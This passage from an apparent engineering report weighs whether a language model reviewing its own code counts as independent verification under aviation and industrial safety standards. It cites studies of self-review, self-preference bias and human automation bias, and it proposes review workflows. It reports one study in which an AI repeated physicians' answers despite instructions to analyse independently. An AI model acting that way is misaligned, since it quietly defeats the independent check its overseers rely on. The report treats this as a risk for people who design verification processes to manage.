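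*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the Level A example. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 contest problems, so the errors arose naturally. Each model then reviewed both its own programs and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the program but could not run it, and had to return either the original or a corrected version.

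| Writer | Failing drafts | Fixed by the same model | Fixed by the other model | Working drafts broken by the same model | Working drafts broken by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 21 | 26 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two-thirds of its own failing programs, so a model can find some of its own errors. Claude fixed five more of those programs. But GPT-5.5 did no better than Claude itself on Claude's failing programs, and it broke 13 programs that had worked.

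Claude was also the better programmer, so its success with GPT-5.5's code could reflect skill and not difference. Comparing all four pairings helps to separate the two. Let *q(w, r)* be the share of writer *w*'s failing drafts that still fail after reviewer *r* has finished. For models A and B, a simple estimate of the extra misses caused by using the same model is

penalty = ½ × [*q*(A, A) + *q*(B, B) − *q*(A, B) − *q*(B, A)]

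The formula cancels out differences in the models' general reviewing skill, because each reviewer's skill affects one added term and one subtracted term. It cancels out differences in how hard each writer's errors are to find for the same reason. With the results from Xiang and colleagues, the penalty is ½ × (36% + 70% − 21% − 70%), or about 8 percentage points. Only ten Claude drafts failed, so the true penalty could be zero or several times larger.

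Fixing a program is also a slightly different task from finding its error. A reviewer might notice a fault but repair it badly. One of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the testing software from reading the program. In a DO-178C review, the reviewer would record a discrepancy for an engineer to examine rather than change the program, so some of the 13 broken programs would have been false alarms.

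*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of code, documents and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 items and planted five errors in each. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, almost as many as the 82 found by the mixed pair, so much of the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a second model. The results also varied between runs, with single reviews by Claude finding 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 errors.

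Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code but lower on documents. If that holds for engineering work, a company might gain more from a second model when checking a safety analysis than when checking source code. The result is tentative because software matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand. Claude planted the errors itself, so they may also differ from the ones it makes naturally.

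In the broadest comparison, *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured how much more often answers accepted by a verifying model were correct than answers overall. If 60% of all answers were correct but 75% of the accepted ones were, the gain would be 15 percentage points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another family of models.

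Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family. Some of these models already check their work while solving a problem. Qwen3 did so in 96% of its answers, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Lu and colleagues suggest that this leaves less for a separate review to find. This could also explain why Claude gained so little from reviewing its own programs. A better M might make fewer errors and still be poor at finding those that remain.

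### Gaps in knowledge, familiar output and shared context

Two sessions of M could miss the same error for several reasons, which need different remedies. M may lack the knowledge to recognise the error. It may favour code or reasoning that resembles its own. Or something both sessions read, such as a misleading comment, may have caused the error.

A gap in knowledge is the hardest cause of shared misses to remove without changing the model. In Song's experiment, 60% of the errors found by either the original Claude session or a fresh one were found by both. For two fresh sessions, the figure was 52%. Starting a fresh session therefore seems to have done little to change which errors Claude found. The figure for Claude and GPT-5.4 was 46%, although differences in the number of errors each model found could account for some of the drop.

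Using a different model as the judge doesn't necessarily remove bias toward familiar output. Research from 2024 found that language models rate their own output too highly. Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges and found that each also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

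This could look like favouritism even if the judge had no preference. The judges had no answer key, so a judge that made the same mistake would mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found similar inflation when they used one model's answers as the key for marking another's. Style could not have influenced that result, which suggests that shared mistakes explain at least some of what researchers call self-preference.

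Shared context has a large measured effect on how many faults a model's tests detect. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write programs and kept faulty ones that the existing tests did not expose too easily. Tests that a model wrote after seeing the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote from the task description alone. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

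Song found no clear improvement from a fresh session, but this does not contradict the result for tests, because a reviewer in a fresh session still has to read the faulty code. M's user could get some of the benefit by asking M to write down the expected behaviour, or the tests, before it sees the code. This would not help if M misread the requirement, and tests written without the code still missed three-quarters of the faults.

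| Change | What it could remove | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Influence of the earlier conversation | Song: a score combining errors found and false alarms rose from 27.1% to 28.6%, not a clear difference |
| Writing tests without seeing the code | Influence of the faulty code | Konstantinou and colleagues: faults detected rose from about 14% to 25% |
| Different prompt | Some effects of wording | Nogueira and colleagues: share of the possible voting benefit rose from 41% to 44% |
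| Further training in reasoning | Errors the model can catch while working | Lu and colleagues: less gain from checking its own answers, more from checking other families' answers |
| Different model | Some gaps in knowledge and some preference | Nogueira and colleagues: share of the possible voting benefit rose from 27% to 44% |

These percentages measure different things, so the sizes of the improvements are not directly comparable. Using a different model also does not remove every shared cause of error. For example, if the project's glossary wrongly defines "last valid value", reviewers from two suppliers could both follow that definition.

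A different model also makes mistakes of its own. Song classified 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from the other suppliers' models as caused by gaps in those models' knowledge. In most of these, the model wrongly claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. An engineer has to investigate such claims, and might damage correct code by accepting one.

### From contest problems to safety projects

None of these experiments used requirements, safety analyses or other work products from a project under DO-178C, IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. Knight and Leveson's anti-missile specification came from an aerospace company, but their programmers did not work under any of these standards. The language-model experiments also did not test human reviewers on the same errors, so they cannot show whether M would be worse than Engineer B.

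Experiments that use contest problems probably understate the danger of shared misreadings. Nogueira and colleagues chose their problems partly because they were precise and had one correct behaviour, which makes programs easy to compare. Engineering requirements are often less clear. An experiment in which every requirement has an obvious meaning can provide little evidence about the errors that discussion paper 19 mainly addresses.

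In other ways the experiments may be too pessimistic about M. The reviewers in the study by Xiang and colleagues had one attempt and could not run the code. An assessor on a real project could use a simulator, look up related requirements and ask an engineer to explain an unclear sentence. Any of these could expose an error that M would miss by reading alone.

Many of the models were small or old by late 2026. Newer ones should make fewer errors, but that doesn't mean they will catch a larger share of their own. In the comparison by Xiang and colleagues, Claude's unreviewed code failed on 10 problems, while GPT-5.5's code still failed on 12 after Claude had reviewed it. Choosing the model that wrote better code improved the final result slightly more than adding a different reviewer, although Claude caught few of its own remaining errors.

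The evidence therefore shows that a fresh session of M is more likely than an independent checker to miss the errors that the first session missed, but it can still catch some of them. How much more likely remains uncertain, especially for ambiguous requirements.

### An experiment that could decide the question

A better experiment would start with low-level requirements from real Level A projects, including any ambiguous sentences. M and P, a model from another supplier, would each write code from them, and nobody would plant errors in it.

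Engineers would then look for the errors without using either model. They could test the code on the intended hardware, compare it with software already in service, and ask the people who wrote the requirements what they meant. They would still miss some errors, so the researchers would have to report that the true miss rates could be higher.

Fresh sessions of M and P would review both sets of code, along with human engineers from inside and outside the author's team. The researchers would first measure each reviewer's skill with a separate test on errors from older, human-written software. All reviewers would get the same requirements and equal access to tools. The reviewers would report discrepancies without changing the code, and the researchers would count false alarms as well as misses.

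The four pairings of M and P would give the same-model penalty by the formula above. If a typical reviewer misses about 35% of errors, the researchers would need roughly 180 errors from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of 10 percentage points. At the earlier assumed rate of one faulty function in a hundred, that would take about 18,000 functions per model, which helps explain why nobody has run this experiment.

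A few additional tests would show why M missed its own errors. The researchers could rewrite some of M's code in another style without changing what it does. If M then found more errors, a preference for familiar output would be a likely cause of the earlier misses. To measure the effect of shared context, they could remove the comments or have M state the expected behaviour before it saw the code. Errors that M still missed but P found would suggest gaps in M's knowledge.

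They should also report misreadings separately from slips, because a single average could hide the result that matters most for independence.

If the penalty was close to zero and M missed no more errors of either kind than competent engineers did, there would be little reason to reject M just because it had written the code. If the penalty was large, M might still do better than the engineers available to a company, but P would probably be a better choice. Either way, the company would need to repeat the experiment, at least on a smaller scale, before relying on a new version of M.

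## Does a human reviewer restore independence?

Until someone runs that experiment, the company could avoid the question by keeping a person in the review. Engineer B did not write the code, has different training from M, and is accountable for the result. Charrier's call for a human in the loop relies on someone like B to provide the independence that a learned tool lacks. This works only if B finds errors that M missed, and EASA's warning that a human in the loop is not enough suggests that the company should not assume B will.

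### Automation bias

People who work with a reliable machine tend to accept its answers and stop looking for what it missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this tendency, *automation bias*, as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss problems the machine did not flag.

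Suppose M's review lists three minor problems and overlooks the misread airspeed requirement. If B checks those three and signs, B has made an error of omission. Omissions matter most in an independent review, because B is there to find what M missed. A developer surveyed for *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that reviewers would ignore other issues, reasoning that "the bot would have written it".

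Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, down from 79.7%. Very experienced radiologists did better but still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

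*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a review that found people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. So if M improves, B may become less likely to catch the errors that remain.

### Experiments with programmers and requirements

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the code contained an error that the supplied checks did not reveal. One billing program, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The participants knew that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden errors. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

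In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to check the code than run the supplied checks. In 23 of those, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, a participant's test exposed the error but the participant did not recognise it. A log showing that B ran some tests would therefore be weak evidence that B had looked in the right place.

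Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Everyone in the experiment worked with AI, so the results cannot show how many errors people missed because of the agent.

An older experiment with GPT-4 made that comparison. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, to review programs with planted problems. Developers who started from an AI review found a median of 50% of the problems, the same as those working alone. The AI review had already listed 42% on average, so the developers found only about one in seven of the problems it had missed. Those problems may have been harder to find, but the developers also concentrated on the lines the AI had flagged. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines, while those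 working alone commented on 484.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) had 34 students inspect requirements for two video games, once with ChatGPT and once without, for problems such as ambiguities and contradictions. This task is closer to the airspeed example. Detection scores were about 8% higher without ChatGPT, and using it did not save significant time. The uncertainty ranges overlapped and the students were novices, so this is weak evidence about an experienced engineer. Students who began with ChatGPT improved by about 7% between sessions, compared with 12% for those who began without it, which is a reason not to train new reviewers on M's findings.

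Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code may not help much. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners. They looked at code labelled as AI-written for longer, by up to 60% for complex code, but did not read it more thoroughly. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), an experiment with 385 participants, found that the label had no clear effect on whether people accepted wrong changes, but that they accepted more wrong changes when the code was complex.

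None of these experiments varied the deadline to test the effect of time pressure. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked less when rushed. Participants in the main experiment spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though part of the extra time presumably went into the fix. Broccia and colleagues found that longer inspections were associated with lower scores, probably because the more skilled or motivated students also worked faster. Time spent is therefore a poor measure of B's care, although B still needs enough time to read the code.

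### Three ways for B to work with M

**B reviews first.** B reads the code against the original requirement and records every discrepancy before seeing M's findings. This can catch everything B would find alone, plus errors that only M finds. The company can lock B's findings with a time stamp before it releases M's. It should also keep B's reasons for any later change, since B might withdraw a correct finding after seeing that M did not report it.

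A locked record is less useful if B finds nothing, because an empty list looks the same whether or not B read the code. B should therefore write down what each requirement means and which lines implement it. For the airspeed function, B might write that a reading is valid only if the sensor's flag marks it as valid, and name the line that tests the flag. B should write this without reading M's comments or explanations, which could lead B to repeat M's misreading.

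**B sees M's findings first.** B can reject M's false alarms and confirm its correct findings, but will catch what M missed only by continuing to search. Developers may well prefer this arrangement. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers in a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred to start from an AI review, depending on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The final report would not show which judgements were B's own. The best evidence of B's own work would be that B found discrepancies missing from M's list, or errors that the company had planted and left off it.

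**B samples M's reviews.** B picks a tenth of M's reviews at random and repeats them without first seeing M's findings. The results can help estimate M's miss rate, but B can catch M's misses only in that tenth and has made no judgement about the rest of the code. The company needs to record how the sample was drawn and what B found.

The earlier invented example gives a sense of scale. M's own review left 7.2 of the 14.75 expected errors. Suppose B is the better of the two alternative reviewers there, who finds 60% of errors of any kind:

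| Way of working | Expected errors left |
|---|---|
| M reviews alone | 7.2 |
| B samples a tenth of M's reviews | 6.8 |
| B sees M's findings first, then finds 14% of the errors M missed | 6.2 |
| B reviews alone | 5.9 |
| B reviews first, then sees M's findings | 2.9 |

The 14% is the rough rate from the experiment by Tufano and colleagues. If B found more than about 19% of the errors M missed, seeing M's findings first would leave fewer errors than B working alone. If B still searched as carefully after seeing M's findings, 2.9 errors would remain, the same as when B reviews first, so the order matters only through its effect on B's attention.

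Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, makes a similar comparison for hazard analysis. In this model, an engineer finds 85% of the safety issues when working alone, 68% when starting from an AI's analysis, and 90% when consulting the AI afterwards. Siddique chose the model's inputs for illustration and did not measure them. The AI-first figure also assumes that managers cut the engineer's time by 40%, while the AI-afterwards figure assumes no cut. Removing the cut raises the AI-first figure only to 70%, so most of the loss comes from the assumed effects on the engineer's thinking.

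A medical trial is the best evidence that order may matter less. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 physicians work on difficult diagnoses. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who gave their own answer first scored 82% after seeing the AI's, and the difference was not significant. Physicians scored 75% without AI. But the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so following it usually helped. The company needs to know what B does when M is wrong, and an average score may not show that.

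Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the AI repeated physicians' answers when it could see them, despite instructions to analyse the case independently first. If B reviews first, M should therefore not see B's findings either.

Two hazard analyses can look identical even if an engineer thought one through and only edited an AI's draft of the other. Siddique suggests that assessors ask how each analysis was produced and where its safety claims came from. If the AI wrote the first draft, they should also ask for evidence that it was good enough at that task. An assessor could ask the same questions about B's code review.

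### How much code B can read

The developers in the study by Tufano and colleagues spent more than 50 hours on 72 reviews of programs averaging about 250 lines, or roughly 350 lines an hour. Khojah and colleagues allowed up to ten minutes for files of about 77 lines, which comes to about 460 lines an hour for anyone who used all the time. Assume that B reads 400 lines an hour and can concentrate for five hours a day. The number of reviewers the company needs is then

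reviewers = lines M writes per day / (400 × 5)

If M writes 20,000 lines a day, the company needs ten reviewers to keep up. B alone would need 50 working days to read a 100,000-line program. If M drafts the program in five days and B has five days to review it, B has to read 4,000 lines an hour or skip nine-tenths of the code.

The assumed reading speed is probably too high for Level A work. The programs in both experiments were small, and the developers did not have to compare them with detailed flight-control requirements. At that speed, developers working without AI still missed about half of the planted problems. Even an AI review that correctly listed every planted problem did not save time, because the developers had to check each comment.

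Some software projects may already be reviewing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects on GitHub. About 80% of changes with no detected AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use, although this gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor. For accounts that used automation to submit large numbers of changes, the review rate fell below 30%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines also declined for all three groups.

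Individual reviewers can become less careful in the same way. One developer in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier, but another reported spending more time on checks. The company can avoid some of this pressure by limiting M's output to what B can read, or by claiming credit for B's review only on the code B has read.

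### Help from AI, responsibility and planted errors

AI findings can help people catch more errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with AI help. People and AI may also notice different problems. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of committee members at the AAAI conference, which had added AI reviews of research papers. Of those who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

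For code, the work might be divided by kind of error. In a small test in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. AI reviewers without a specification detected bugs that required knowledge of the field at rates ranging from 0% to 100%. M could therefore do much of the searching for slips while B concentrates on what the requirements mean.

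But B would have to resist M's incorrect advice. In the study of 46 physicians, resistance to incorrect advice fell from 92% to 35% when the advice came with a citation that seemed to support it. M's review could also quote the airspeed requirement to support its misreading.

B may also be legally responsible if the software fails, which is a reason for care that most experimental volunteers lack. One participant in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no automation bias in studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work. These differences are a good reason not to apply failure rates from short laboratory tasks directly to B.

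Responsibility can make B search harder, but it does not give B the knowledge to recognise an error or the time to read the code. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that people can keep formal responsibility without understanding the work well enough to exercise it. B's signature shows who accepted the code, but as Tan observes, recorded acceptance does not establish that the work is correct.

The company can test whether B is still looking for errors by planting some in a separate copy of the code and leaving them out of M's findings. If B found all 20 planted errors, the 3/*n* rule would put B's miss rate for errors of that kind at no more than about 15%. The planted errors should include misread requirements as well as typos.

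Planted errors may also keep B alert. Participants fixed 28% of hidden errors before Dissanayake and colleagues showed them their results from the first three tasks, and 51% afterwards, although practice probably helped too. A single warning seems to wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the results support planting errors regularly rather than testing B once a year.

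### When B's review is a separate check

B's review counts as a separate check on M's work if B works from the original requirement and reaches a judgement before seeing M's findings. B also needs the skill to recognise a misreading, enough time to read all the code for which the company claims credit, and the authority to reject that code. B's results on planted errors should show that B meets this standard. DO-178C's wording is less strict, because B can satisfy it by reading the code while consulting M's findings.

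If B starts from M's list, the company should treat the review as partly M's work unless it has evidence that B finds the errors M leaves out. If B reviews only a sample of the code, the review is a separate check of that sample and a test of M for the rest.

The assessors in the SIL 3 and ASIL D cases need the same protection, because they may use M to search for gaps in documents that M helped write. Before opening M's report, the reactor assessor should work out how fast the pressure can rise and how quickly the valves must close.
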